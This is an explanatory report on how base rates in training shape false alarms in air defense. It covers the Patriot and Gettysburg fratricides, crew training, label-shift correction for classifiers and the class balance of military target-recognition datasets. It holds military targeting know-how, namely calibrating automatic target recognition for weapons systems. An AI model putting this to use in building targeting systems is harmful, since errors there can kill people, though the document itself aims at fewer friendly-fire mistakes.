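The order to keep Patriot launchers on standby in Iraq had a similar purpose. But a second look helps only if the person already has the information to notice the mistake, so it would not have helped a crew that believed a false missile label.

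Habitual firing does not explain the Vincennes shootdown well, because Rogers held his fire when the aircraft passed 20 miles and fired only after several more reports. It better explains why a Patriot crew shot down the Tornado, since instructors had taught Patriot crews to react fast and this crew had between ten seconds and a minute to decide. But the software had labeled the track a missile, and nothing suggests that the crew had recognized it as friendly when they fired.

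### From students to crews under fire

Most participants in this research were students or volunteers who looked at pictures alone, in no danger. Professionals seem about as susceptible. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between novices and professional searchers such as radiologists and security officers. In a 2013 study by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, radiologists missed 30% of cancers in test cases hidden among their normal work, but only 12% when half the cases were cancers. So the crews' training and experience would probably not have made them immune.

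A more serious difference is the kind of judgment involved. People in the laboratory make hundreds of quick judgments in an hour and learn how often targets appear as they go, much like a petty officer who labels tracks all day or a Patriot crew in a simulated battle. A captain decides once whether to fire, after hearing from several officers. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how the Vincennes's operators may have labeled and reported the aircraft than of why Rogers turned the key.

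Working in teams could reduce or increase errors. A colleague with a different criterion may object, as one officer did when he suggested that the aircraft might be commercial. But people who have trained together on the same scenarios are likely to have similar expectations.

The participants also lost nothing by missing a picture of a metal tool, so these experiments don't measure how personal danger affects the criterion. An experimenter could vary the penalty for a miss along with the base rate, but could hardly reproduce that danger.

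Targets were also much more common in the experiments than over Iraq. Most of the low-prevalence conditions that Caruso and colleagues analyzed had targets on 2–5% of trials, and few went below 1%. Over Iraq, there was one engaged missile for every 4,600 friendly sorties. The laboratory rates are closer to the share of hostile tracks among those that still need a decision, which was 9% in the earlier example.

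The largest gap in the evidence is whether a criterion lasts for weeks. Madhavan and colleagues tested their students immediately after training, and Wolfe's screeners went straight from one block to the next. The Vincennes's last recorded exercise before it fired on Flight 655 ended on 24 May, 40 days earlier, and its crew watched the Gulf's traffic nearly every day in between. In Wolfe and Van Wert's second experiment, people shifted their criterion as prevalence changed within a single session. If the crew adapted even a tenth as fast, little of what it had learned in exercises about how often hostile targets appear would have remained by July.

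This could have happened more slowly because the crew had little feedback on their suspicions and because almost all the doubtful tracks that ships challenged were Iranian military aircraft. A criterion learned in simulated battles might also return when the setting resembles one, with weapons firing and officers shouting reports. This is plausible, and Son and colleagues' result on similar-looking tasks gives it some support, but the experiments described here did not test whether danger can bring back an old criterion.

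There seems to be no published experiment that has trained air defense crews practice with one share of hostile tracks, tests them with another, and counts the harmless aircraft they engage. Such an experiment would not be hard to run on existing simulators. Two groups of crews could fight the same number of attackers, one with a few friendly aircraft around them and the other with many. Both groups would then stand the same quiet watch a day, a week and a month later. A third group would need to practice on many kinds of harmless track while attackers remained in the majority, to separate the effect of expecting attackers from skill at recognizing harmless tracks.

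## Patriot and Aegis crew training from 2004 to 2026

When the Army reconsidered Patriot training after the Iraq war, its main outside advice came from the Defense Science Board, which completed a classified review of Patriot in late 2004. In unclassified extracts that Hawley quotes, the board recommended moving away from fully automatic operation, so that operators would understand and control each engagement. It also wanted crews to practice on "confusing and complex scenarios that contain unbriefed surprises".

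A month earlier, Hawley's team had given similar advice to Major General Michael Vane, the commander of Fort Bliss, who worried about what he called operators' "absolute trust in automation". The team advised the Army to rethink which decisions it left to the software and how much expertise a crew needed.

Neither recommendation specified how many friendly aircraft a scenario should contain, so a designer could follow both and still make nearly all the tracks hostile.

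### What supervisory control demands of a crew

Under supervisory control, a person oversees an automated process and steps in when it goes wrong. Hawley and Mares considered this control effective only if soldiers made the final decision to fire. A crew that approves every software recommendation does not meet their standard, even if a soldier presses the button each time.

Hawley and Mares wanted training to suit the way experts decide under time pressure. According to the psychologist Gary Klein, experts notice cues, recognize a familiar pattern and recall what they did when they last saw it. They then imagine how the same action would turn out this time, and go ahead if they foresee no problem. In the textbook method, by contrast, a commander lists the options, scores each against weighted criteria and picks the best.

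If Klein is right, the tracks a crew has practiced on matter a great deal, because people can only recognize patterns they have met before. An operator who has seen a hundred simulated missiles but never a friendly jet with a broken transponder is likely to see a doubtful track as a missile. Hawley and Mares did not apply the theory to the mix of tracks, but they did warn against letting trainees treat the few surprises they met in training as representative of everything they would meet in combat.

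Hawley and Mares proposed training crews in two stages. Crews would first master ordinary air battles with few ambiguities, gaining "routine expertise". Instructors would then make the scenarios more varied and strange, so that crews developed "adaptive expertise", learning to notice when something was out of the ordinary and to stop and think. In both stages, instructors would explain promptly why each decision was right or wrong.

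The laboratory evidence supports prompt feedback but gives some reason to worry about the order of the stages. If nearly all the tracks in the ordinary battles are hostile, a crew will first learn to call tracks hostile too readily and then have to unlearn it.

Crews must also learn how often to doubt the software. Hawley and Mares described a "fine line between blind faith in the system and wholesale mistrust". The right amount of doubt depends on what share of the software's missile labels are false. In 2003, nine of the 11 labels on which American crews fired were correct. If that was typical of all the software's missile labels, a crew that considered shooting down a friendly aircraft as bad as letting a missile through should have rejected a label only when the other evidence favored a friendly aircraft by more than 4.5 to 1. If half the labels in training were false, the crew would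 learn to reject a label whenever the other evidence favored a friendly aircraft even slightly. This would protect aircraft but let more missiles through, so an instructor can include too many false labels as well as too few.

Hawley and Mares cited an estimate by the psychologist Donald Norman that a novice needs at least 5,000 hours of practice, or two years of full-time work, to become an entry-level expert in a complex activity. The Army battalion they described expected its crews to pass the highest certification within 270 days, a little over a third of the two years. Norman's figure includes earlier schooling, but unit trainers generally thought that soldiers fresh from school fell short of even the basic standard they had officially met. The estimate is a rule of thumb, and a crew could reach 5,000 hours by practicing only hostile-heavy scenarios.

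### The test of Patriot's new software

The Army developed a software package called Post-Deployment Build 6 (PDB-6) to correct many of the faults that had contributed to the shootdowns in Iraq. A unit trained on it from autumn 2005 to summer 2006 for an operational test, and Hawley's team evaluated how well the soldiers could use it.

The Army also used the test to try out a Fire Coordination Center in the battalion's command post, similar to the combat information center on an Aegis cruiser. If it worked, the center would take over the decision to fire from the small crews in the vans. A larger team with a fuller air picture can check the software's labels against more information, although the team on the Aegis cruiser Vincennes had still misidentified an airliner. A larger team also needs time to talk. The Army therefore had to show that the center made better decisions and made them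 quickly enough to stop a ballistic missile.

The test unit completed its training events, but neither individual soldiers nor crews met their performance objectives. Hawley blamed trainers for focusing on whether events took place rather than on what soldiers could do afterward. Trainers also paid too little attention to air battles, the unit's main task in the test, and gave crews inadequate feedback. The unit's standards and training methods were also poor.

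According to Hawley, fratricides and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent" during the test. He gives no count of the simulated fratricides or the friendly flights, so readers cannot calculate the test's false-alarm rate or compare it with the one in Iraq.

The causes are also uncertain. As in 2003, the system sometimes dropped tracks, matched them wrongly or lost its network connection. Any of these faults can mislead a good crew, but a crew that has not mastered its equipment will make mistakes even when the air picture is perfect. Hawley warned that the poor training undermined any conclusion about whether the new software and the coordination center were improvements.

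His team had been urging the Army to reform its training, so it was not neutral. However, the Army Evaluation Center, which assessed the system as a whole, also concluded that operators needed more training for PDB-6 than the Army's standard provided.

According to Hawley, the official request to release PDB-6 to units mostly ignored these problems. The Army's test rules classified soldiers' performance as a matter of "supportability" rather than of how well the system worked. Testers thought questionnaires were mostly enough to assess it, but operators new to a system cannot report what they have failed to understand about it.

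Hawley's team and the air defense school demonstrated new methods for training units, and the Army began to revise its courses to put more weight on active thinking and less on drills. Hawley called the demonstration a "tentative first step". In September 2007, more than four years after the shootdowns, he had no results to report on whether the new methods reduced false alarms.

### The Gettysburg fires on its own carrier's jets

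In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the USS Gettysburg, an Aegis cruiser of the same class as the Vincennes, fired missiles at two US Navy F/A-18s over the Red Sea. It shot down one and narrowly missed the other. Nobody died. The jets belonged to the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman, and the Gettysburg was responsible for defending the carrier and the ships around it from air attack.

The Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement in Yemen, had been attacking ships in the region for about a year. They had tried to hit the US Navy more than 200 times since October 2023, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which draws on the Navy's investigation. That is about one attempt every two days against the whole force. Even if each attempt involved several weapons, friendly flights from the carriers must have greatly outnumbered the incoming weapons.

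On the evening of 21 December, the Truman's jets attacked targets in Yemen. The cruiser Gettysburg had not taken part in planning the strike. The air and missile defense commander had not fully approved the air wing's briefing on air defense that night, and the briefing did not reach every unit involved. The Houthis then launched drones and anti-ship cruise missiles sooner than expected, and commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the ships. Captain Justin Hodges, who commanded the Gettysburg, told investigators that this surprised him. He had called his superiors at the time to express concern.

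The cruiser's equipment for recognizing friendly aircraft was unreliable. Link 16, the data link on which ships and aircraft share their positions, was down from about 6 p.m. until just after 9 p.m. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes several intermittent IFF faults. The ship sometimes displayed out-of-date replies and sometimes failed to show replies in Mode 5, the successor to Mode 4. The operators on watch did not know IFF was not working. The crew had also reduced the ship's radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before firing. An early-warning aircraft overhead was also having radar trouble.

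As the last jets came back, observers on the Gettysburg believed all friendly aircraft had already landed. Operators labeled two of the jets "unknown", and the ship's crew mistook them for cruise missiles. Both jets were flying toward the carrier, as a missile aimed at it would. The crew of the first jet ejected before the Gettysburg's missile hit. A second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other jet. The Gettysburg also targeted a third F/A-18 but did not fire at it.

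Others in the carrier's group had information that could have prevented this. At about the time of the first launch, the group's legal officer noticed that a supposed missile had a friendly symbol. Someone then said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." Almost five minutes passed before the officer in charge of the group's watch ordered a cease-fire.

### Whether the crew expected attackers

The "expectation" the investigators referred to was the crew's "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working. That belief, together with the belief that every friendly aircraft had landed, could have led even an unbiased crew to fire.

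As an invented example, suppose that three friendly jets are still in the air and the crew expects one more missile. The odds that a given unknown track is the missile are 1 to 3. If the crew is 95% sure that all the jets have landed, it expects only 0.15 friendly tracks, and the odds rise to almost 7 to 1. If it also believes that 95% of friendly aircraft answer IFF, a missing reply multiplies the odds by 20, to more than 130 to 1. But if the ship cannot display any replies, their absence is not evidence, and the odds should have stayed at 1 to 3. A crew can therefore become almost certain of an attack, whatever scenarios it has practiced, because it falsely believes that the jets have landed and that the ship would display their replies.

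The second unknown track did not make an attack much more likely either, because a fault in the ship's own IFF can hide the replies of every friendly aircraft at once.

The attack that same night is a more convincing explanation than long exposure to real attacks, because the Gettysburg had entered the theater only days earlier, on 18 December. Business Insider reported that the cruiser had been fending off missiles and drones shortly before it fired on the jets, and that there appeared to be some confusion over whether the threat had ended. OTA had reported that gunners who had just come under attack in exercises were similarly ready to see attackers.

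Some of that readiness is justified because another missile is more likely just after a salvo than on a quiet night. The published findings do not establish whether the crew overestimated the danger. Missing a cruise missile could also have killed many people on the carrier, which gave the crew a reason to fire on weaker evidence.

The Gettysburg's crew may have formed expectations before it reached the Red Sea. Ships bound there presumably practiced a good deal against Houthi weapons, but there seems to be no public count of the hostile and friendly tracks in the ship's exercises, so it is impossible to say how much, if at all, those exercises shaped the crew's expectations.

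### Too little practice with the carrier

The Navy's investigators did fault the training, but for a different reason. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists a lack of training with the rest of the carrier's group among the causes. The cruiser Gettysburg and the Truman spent nearly 60% of their time at sea apart, and the Gettysburg operated with the group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown. One official told investigators he would have liked more than two days of group training at sea, because there was no time to try a different approach when something did not work.

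Operating with a carrier also lets a cruiser's crew watch friendly aircraft take off, change tasks and return. The crew can learn what a returning jet looks like on the screen when its IFF reply is missing, and whom to ask about it. The Gettysburg's crew had little chance to do this. The investigators stressed poor communication and procedures, and did not describe the problem as a shortage of practice on harmless tracks, but those failings are hard to separate from a lack of such practice. The Vincennes's crew had a similar gap in their experience with airliners.

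More practice of this kind might have helped the crew question the "unknown" labels. It would have been less useful if nobody told them the IFF display was faulty, because they would still have treated a missing reply as strong evidence. An exercise could cover both problems if instructors switched off part of the IFF display without warning and had friendly jets return while simulated missiles were still arriving.

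The investigators also blamed a lack of "forceful backup", which means speaking up firmly when a colleague or superior seems to be making a mistake. According to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*, they found that people across the group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown, and had trained and been certified in forceful backup.

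Hawley and Mares had recommended similar teamwork training for Patriot crews in 2007, based on airline practice. They cited Army research in which such training significantly improved aircrew performance. The Gettysburg case suggests that certification is poor evidence that people will speak up during an attack, though it does not refute the Army research. The investigators thought fatigue could also have played a role.

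The Navy judged Hodges more harshly than it had judged Rogers in 1988. Fogarty and his superiors had asked whether Rogers acted properly on the information he received. The later investigators considered all the information available to Hodges and his crew, and called his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that the investigators also criticized the crew for relying too much on the ship's technology. The Navy had removed Hodges from command in January 2025.

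Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, accepted some of the blame. He wrote that he had failed to assess the combined risk from the group's faulty equipment and limited proficiency, and that an accurate assessment would have encouraged "a questioning attitude". Someone who knows that IFF has been failing for weeks has a specific reason to question a missing reply, which is much easier to act on than general advice to be skeptical when a missile may be on its way.

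### What crews practice now

The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, officials told TWZ. It found that the IFF problem also affected other ships. It has also started 15 training initiatives, led by its development center for surface and mine warfare. A senior official told Breaking Defense about a new Office of Warfighting Advantage, whose job is to make sure lessons from such accidents reach future training. In these accounts, the officials did not mention how many friendly or civil aircraft the crews' training scenarios would include.

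No public Army, Navy or test-office document seems to give the mix of tracks in current Patriot or Aegis simulators and certification exercises. Certification alone does not show whether the mix is realistic. The same official said that fleet commanders certify only units with the people, training and equipment for their mission, yet investigators found that the Gettysburg's watch team was not proficient enough. Hawley and Mares had likewise warned Army commanders not to assume that a certified crew is a qualified one.

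More than 30 American surface warships have taken part in the recent fighting in the Middle East. If those ships kept their radar data, the services could build exercises that replay whole watches with the real proportions of friendly, civil and hostile tracks. The exercises would need to include uneventful watches as well as attacks, because recorded attacks alone would again give crews far too many hostile tracks.

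## Class imbalance in training data for AI target recognition

The effect of the mix of examples is easier to study in automatic target recognition than in air defense crews. Developers publish some of their datasets, so anyone can count the examples, and for a common kind of program a short derivation shows how the mix affects the output. For crews, nobody outside the services can count the tracks in the exercises, and the effect of the mix must be inferred.

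### How a classifier absorbs the class shares

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a radar image or a track, to one of several classes. Most classifiers built recently are neural networks. Such a network gives each class a raw score, called a logit, and converts the scores into numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. People usually read these numbers as probabilities.

In training, the developer feeds the network one labeled example after another. The penalty for each example is usually the "cross-entropy", which is minus the logarithm of the number the network assigned to the correct class. An algorithm then adjusts the network slightly to reduce the penalty.

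Suppose the training data contain many tracks with exactly the same speed, altitude and other measurements, and a fraction f of them are hostile. The network must give all of them the same output q for "hostile", so its average penalty on them is

−f log q − (1−f) log(1−q)

This is smallest when q equals f, so the network does best by outputting the fraction of such tracks that were hostile in the training data.

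That fraction depends on how often hostile and harmless tracks look like this, and on how many of each the developer included. By Bayes' rule, the odds f/(1−f) equal the likelihood ratio times the ratio of hostile to harmless tracks in the training set. The network's outputs therefore reflect the training base rate, even though it is never an explicit input.

A network's output for a given track depends on the share of hostile tracks in its training data. If the track's measurements are 19 times as likely for a hostile aircraft as for a harmless one, a network trained on equal numbers of each should output a 0.95 probability that the track is hostile. With 87% hostile training tracks, as in the Army's 1996 plan for testing Patriot, the output should be 0.992. With 0.1%, it should be 0.019.

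### The label shift correction

Label shift is a change in class shares between training and use while each class still looks the same. Write x for the measurements and y for a class. Bayes' rule then gives

P_train(y given x) = P(x given y) × P_train(y) ÷ P_train(x)

P_use(y given x) = P(x given y) × P_use(y) ÷ P_use(x)

Because each class looks the same in both settings, P(x given y) cancels when we divide the second line by the first:

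P_use(y given x) = P_train(y given x) × [P_use(y) ÷ P_train(y)] × [P_train(x) ÷ P_use(x)]

The last bracket is the same for every class, so we don't need to know it. We multiply each class's output by the ratio of the class's share in use to its share in training, then divide the results by their sum so that they add up to 1.

Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, gave an early statement of the problem in 2002. Their example was the medical case-control study, where the share of sick people in the data does not reflect their share in the population. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, gives the two-class formula, which works as follows for a score of 0.95 from a balanced training set when 0.1% of tracks are hostile:

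- Hostile: 0.95 × 0.001/0.5 = 0.0019
- Not hostile: 0.05 × 0.999/0.5 = 0.0999
- Corrected score: 0.0019 ÷ (0.0019 + 0.0999) = about 0.019

The correction divides the odds of every track by 999, so it doesn't change how the tracks rank by threat. It is equivalent to moving the threshold for action. A track's original score must exceed 0.999 for the track to be more likely hostile than not. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold on the original score falls to about 0.91, and a crew should treat the track that scored 0.95 as hostile after all.

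The correction requires the share of tracks that are hostile during operation, which can change within minutes. If a raid begins and 80% of tracks are hostile, the same 0.95 should become 0.987. Software can try to estimate the share from the classifier's own outputs. One standard method starts with a guess at the share of each class, corrects every output accordingly, averages the corrected outputs to get a new guess, and repeats until the guess barely changes. *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (2025) describes estimating class shares during operation and reweighting the outputs of an already trained classifier.

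Estimates of the base rate from a program's own output will be poor when attackers are very rare. Suppose a program with a 95% hit rate and a 5% false-alarm rate examines 10,000 tracks. It will flag about 500 if none are hostile and 509 if ten are. Chance typically moves the count by about 22, and a false-alarm rate of 5.1% would add ten flags. A program that uses the full scores can do somewhat better than one that counts flags, but its estimate will still depend on very precise measurement of its false-alarm behavior. Intelligence and recent experience are probably better sources for the base rate.

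### When the correction fails

The derivation assumed that the classifier is calibrated, meaning that its outputs match the fractions in the training data, but often it isn't. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) notes that classifiers tend to be overconfident and need calibrating before their outputs are corrected. Suppose a network trained on balanced data gives 0.999 to a group of tracks of which only 95% are hostile. The correction turns 0.999 into 0.5, when the right answer is 0.019, so a small error in the original output makes these tracks seem about 27 times as likely to be hostile as they are.

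Developers can reduce this problem by refitting the outputs to labeled examples kept out of training. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) found that a separate adjustment for each class tended to work better than the popular method, which makes all outputs more or less extreme by a common factor. But to check that only one track in 1,000 with a score of 0.999 is harmless, a developer needs several thousand labeled tracks with that score.

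Calibration can't help with kinds of object that were absent from training. The network's outputs add up to 1 across the classes it was trained on, so it must give an unfamiliar civil aircraft one of those labels. The correction also divides by each class's share of the training data, which is zero for an absent class.

Uneven training data can make recognition worse for the types it covers least. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) trained networks to distinguish 40 types of civilian vehicle in radar images. When the training images were all taken at a downward angle of 15 degrees and the test images at 60, the networks identified 22.4% correctly. Shaya then gave all but a few types training images from 60 degrees. Accuracy on those few fell to 9.0%, because the networks assigned most of their images to the better-covered types.

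If the training data covered hostile aircraft from every angle and at every stage of flight but civil aircraft only in cruise, the model would probably misclassify an airliner that had just taken off as hostile in the same way. This is an extrapolation, since all of Shaya's vehicles were civilian.

Methods that estimate class shares do not reliably detect missing classes. In *Label-Space Mismatch Distorts Cross-Cohort Evaluation in Breast Cancer Molecular Subtyping* (2026), the new data used a labeling standard that could not represent one of the classes. The estimation and detection procedures tested missed this problem, which could be identified only from the data's documentation.

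The correction also fails when a class looks different in use than in training. Shaya trained networks on images of vehicles in two open landscapes and tested them in three cluttered ones. Accuracy was 96.8% on new images from the familiar landscapes and 22.8% in the unfamiliar ones. Knowing the true class shares would not have fixed this. In *MASH-Bench* (2026), a test of programs that classify the risk of mass shootings, a classifier found none of the highest-risk cases in data from a new source. Correcting it with the true class shares recovered none of them, because its outputs contained no information for the correction to reweight.

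Correcting for a change in class shares is still worthwhile when the appearance of the classes changes too. *RLSbench* (2023) compared methods that adapt a classifier to data that look different from its training data. When class shares changed severely, popular methods did worse than no adaptation, but adding data balancing and reweighting the outputs by the estimated shares made them better than the unadapted classifier.

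In air defense, the "harmless" class includes airliners, light aircraft, helicopters and friendly fighters, so its overall appearance changes with the mix. A developer can partly solve this by giving each kind of aircraft its own class and share. Filtering is a harder problem, because the harmless tracks that remain after IFF and route checks are unusual. A classifier trained on ordinary traffic will overstate the evidence that these tracks are hostile, even with the correct base rate for the tracks that remain.

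### Remedies and the base rate they imply

Most research on class imbalance starts from the worry that training may produce a program that almost always chooses the common class. If 0.1% of training tracks are hostile, for example, a program that always answers "harmless" is right 99.9% of the time. Developers respond by changing the data, the penalty for errors or the outputs. Each remedy also changes the base rate implicit in the outputs, or the implied base rate.

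Resampling changes the class balance of the training data by discarding examples of the common class (undersampling) or duplicating examples of the rare one (oversampling), usually until the numbers are equal. The implied base rate is then 50%. With 10 hostile tracks and 9,990 harmless ones, undersampling leaves only 20 tracks, while oversampling includes each hostile track 999 times and adds no variety.

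SMOTE, which Chawla and others published in 2002, creates new examples of the rare class. It picks a rare example and one of its nearest neighbors of the same class, then places a new example at a random point on the line between them (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026, *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*). If one attacker flies fast and high and another slow and low, SMOTE may create a third at a medium speed and altitude that no enemy flies at. This changes how the hostile class looks, so the label shift correction no longer applies exactly. Liu measured the gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies. After SMOTE, the correction did not reduce this gap (it went from 0.090 to 0.096), but refitting the outputs to held-out data reduced it to 0.026.

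Class weighting multiplies the penalty for errors on the rare class. In theory, a weight of 999 has the same effect as including each rare example 999 times. With a true share p and a weight w, the implied base rate is wp/(wp + 1 − p), so a weight of 100 raises 0.1% to about 9%. In Liu's tests, however, weighting barely affected calibration. Liu used ensembles of decision trees, and a tree that can fit nearly every training example separately tends to change little when some examples count for more. Developers should therefore measure the implied base rate rather than rely on the formula.

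Focal loss, which Lin and others introduced in 2017, gives hard examples more weight in training. It multiplies the usual penalty by (1−q)^γ, where q is the output for the correct class. With γ set to 2, an example with an output of 0.9 for the correct class counts for 1% of its normal penalty. The formula does not include class proportions, so it does not correspond to any particular base rate. *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation* (2020) proved that the outputs are not true class probabilities and can be too high or too low. For a group of tracks that are 95% hostile, the penalty with γ at 2 is smallest at an output of about 0.75. Correcting 0.75 for a base rate of 0.1% gives 0.3%, while correcting the true 95% gives 1.9%.

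*A Comprehensive Survey on Imbalanced Data Learning* (2025) describes logit adjustment, which takes a class's raw score, adds the logarithm of the class's share in use, and subtracts the logarithm of its share in training. Because the outputs are proportional to exponentials of the raw scores, this is equivalent to the label shift correction. *Improved Balanced Classification with Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions* (2025) credits the method to Menon and others in 2021. In another version, the developer builds the adjustment into the training penalty, so the finished network behaves as if all classes were equally common.

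Logit adjustment has the same weaknesses as the correction. *Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022) stresses that the method requires a calibrated network. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) points out that the method assumes each class looks the same in training and in use, and that a few examples of a rare class may not show how the class will look in use.

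| Remedy | Implied base rate, if 0.1% of the original tracks are hostile | Does the label shift correction undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | Not needed unless the share changes |
| Under- or oversampling to equal numbers | 50% | Yes, in theory |
| SMOTE to equal numbers | About 50%, with altered attackers | No |
| Class weight of 999 | 50% in theory, less in some models | Yes, if the model follows the theory |
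| Focal loss | None in particular | No |
| Logit adjustment | Whatever the developer chooses | It is the same correction |

Recent comparisons give little support for rebalancing as a routine step. *CLIMB* (2025) tried 30 methods on 73 datasets and found that resampling and weighting often did worse than leaving the data unchanged. *Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) retrained medical risk models on ten datasets covering 605,842 patients. Undersampling, oversampling and SMOTE did not improve the models' ability to rank patients by risk, and generally made the predicted risks less accurate.

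The way researchers tested new methods may partly explain the earlier enthusiasm for them. According to Intharah and colleagues, papers that propose a variant of SMOTE report that it beats the original in 79% of decided comparisons, but independent studies find that the gains shrink with strong models and tuned thresholds. Intharah and colleagues also estimate that 37% of applications resample before separating training data from test data. The training data can then include artificial examples built from the test data, which inflates the results.

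Moving the decision threshold is a serious alternative to resampling. *When Single-Dataset Conclusions Fail* (2026) treats its broad effectiveness as established, citing among others a 2021 study of 138 drug-discovery datasets. Class weighting may also have some value. In *Too Sure to Be Safe* (2026), a study of anomaly detection in computer logs, weighting lowered a network's average confidence when it was wrong from 0.996 to 0.718, while resampling hardly lowered it.

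Undersampling did worst in Liu's study. On a dataset with 70 common examples for each rare one, it raised the calibration error from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu attributes this mainly to the small training set it left, about 50 examples, because another sample of that size gave nearly the same error. But that sample was also balanced, so the error could have come from the small size, the false base rate, or both.

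These studies are only indirect evidence about target recognition. Most used tables of numbers instead of images or tracks. The rarest outcome in Andersen's datasets also made up 1.85% of cases, about 18 times the 0.1% in this example. Still, their advice fits the theory. A developer can train on any mix that has enough varied examples of every class, if someone then calibrates the outputs and corrects them for how common each class is in actual use.

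### Vehicles in radar images

Real datasets often lack sufficiently varied examples. The best-known such dataset is MSTAR, which the US Air Force Research Laboratory and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA released in the 1990s. It contains synthetic aperture radar (SAR) images, which a moving radar builds from many echoes and can capture at night and through cloud. *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that more than half of studies on target recognition in SAR images still rely on MSTAR.

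The standard MSTAR test has 3,671 training images and 3,203 test images of ten types of military vehicle, including the T-72 tank and a bulldozer. It has no images of civilian cars or empty ground. A network can confuse one target with another on this test, but it can't raise a false alarm because every image shows a target. The implied base rate of targets is 100%, and no correction can lower it.

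The full release does include 100 images of empty ground, compared with more than 8,000 of vehicles, according to *Soft Segmented Randomization* (2024). Each ground image can be cut into about 130 pieces the size of a vehicle image, or about 13,000 in all. *SAVERS* (2018) used some of these pieces to add a "background" class, but its training set had only 274 of them, compared with 2,747 vehicle images. A radar surveying the countryside would encounter far more empty ground than vehicles.

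A much larger successor, ATRNet-STAR, has the opposite gap, with no military vehicles. Chinese researchers used radar on a drone to image 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of landscape. They report 194,324 images, but Shaya notes that this total counts each image twice, once in each of two coordinate systems. The public release has 97,375 distinct images, each showing one vehicle.

*SAR-GTR* (2025) describes an official setting that combines the two sets by adding MSTAR's ten types to the 40 civilian ones. In the combined set, an American radar of the 1990s imaged every military vehicle, usually centered in the picture on a grass field, while a newer radar with more than twice the resolution imaged every civilian one. A network could therefore learn to separate military from civilian vehicles by recognizing the radar or the field.

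Shaya's results make this a realistic danger. When the center of each MSTAR image was blanked out, leaving only a narrow frame of ground, a network still named the vehicle correctly 73% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. On ATRNet-STAR, it was correct 63% of the time without the vehicle, compared with 2.5% for guessing. A newer network pretrained on about 180,000 other radar images relied on the background even more. Shaya did not test the combined dataset, so we can't assume that a network trained on it would recognize a modern radar image of a tank as military.

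Other radar datasets also tend to cover either military or civilian targets, but not both. According to Liu and colleagues, Gotcha has 13 types of civilian vehicle, NUAAminiSAR has eight types of military vehicle and an airplane, and SAR-ACD has 3,032 images of six types of civil aircraft. Two widely used ship datasets cover many classes but have so few examples of some that researchers often drop those classes from their tests.

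### Overhead and infrared images

Ordinary cameras produce far more data, most of it civilian. VisDrone, a collection of drone footage from Chinese cities and suburbs, has 263 videos and 10,209 still images, with about 2.5 million marked objects. In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) used VisDrone to train detection programs for STORE, a European military dataset with 5,269 marked vehicles, both tanks and ordinary cars. They merged the tanks and cars into one "vehicle" class so that they could test programs trained on civilian pictures. That was sensible for measuring detection, but the results do not show whether a program would mistake a car for a tank.

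*AutoDetect* (2025) uses a small set of 1,456 images with 2,438 labeled objects, and has separate classes for civilian cars, military trucks and military tanks. It has no class for civilian trucks, so a network trained on these images would probably classify a delivery truck as military, whatever base rate someone gave it.

DSIAC, an infrared dataset from the US Department of Defense, includes military and civilian vehicles filmed under similar conditions. *YOLOatr* (2025) lists eight military and two civilian vehicles, each with 32,400 video frames, plus pedestrians. Military vehicles therefore make up 80% of the vehicle frames. The experiments in *YOLOatr* used a tank, an armored scout car, a pickup and an SUV with 3,600 images each, which lowered the military share to 50%. Each vehicle's frames in the dataset also vary little for their number because they come from only 18 one-minute videos,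 so a network might learn to recognize one pickup very well and still recognize other civilian vehicles poorly.

| Dataset | Military | Civil | Empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR, standard test | 6,874 images | 0 | 0 |
| MSTAR with background class, training and test | 5,167 images | 0 | 516 images |
| ATRNet-STAR | 0 | 97,375 images | 0 |
| DSIAC, vehicles only | 259,200 frames | 64,800 frames | None listed |
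| VisDrone, videos and still images | 0 | About 2.5 million objects, including people | Not counted separately |

New military datasets still focus on targets. *Multispectral-Polarization-Infrared Multi-Aperture Camouflaged Vehicle Detection* (2026) presents 3,726 samples of camouflaged vehicles: metal and plastic tanks, metal and plastic missile vehicles, and a jeep. These classes suit a study of camouflage, but the dataset has no separate class for civilian vehicles.

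The military labels in these datasets also do not show whether a vehicle is hostile. They identify its type but not which country it belongs to, and many countries use the T-72. A developer who treats every military label as hostile repeats the mistake of the Vincennes's team, who did not distinguish between identifying an aircraft as an F-14 and establishing that it was attacking.

### Air tracks

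Air defense relies on track data, where the imbalance mostly runs the other way and hostile examples are scarce. Aircraft broadcast their positions through ADS-B, and anyone with a receiver can record them. *Classi-Fly* (2019) used such recordings to sort aircraft into categories by how they fly. *Using Autoencoders To Learn Interesting Features For Detecting Surveillance Aircraft* (2018) reports that a single day of worldwide data came to about 7.9 gigabytes, while its surveillance data covered nine days of flights by just 41 aircraft. Attackers are rarer still, and they have good reason not to broadcast their positions.

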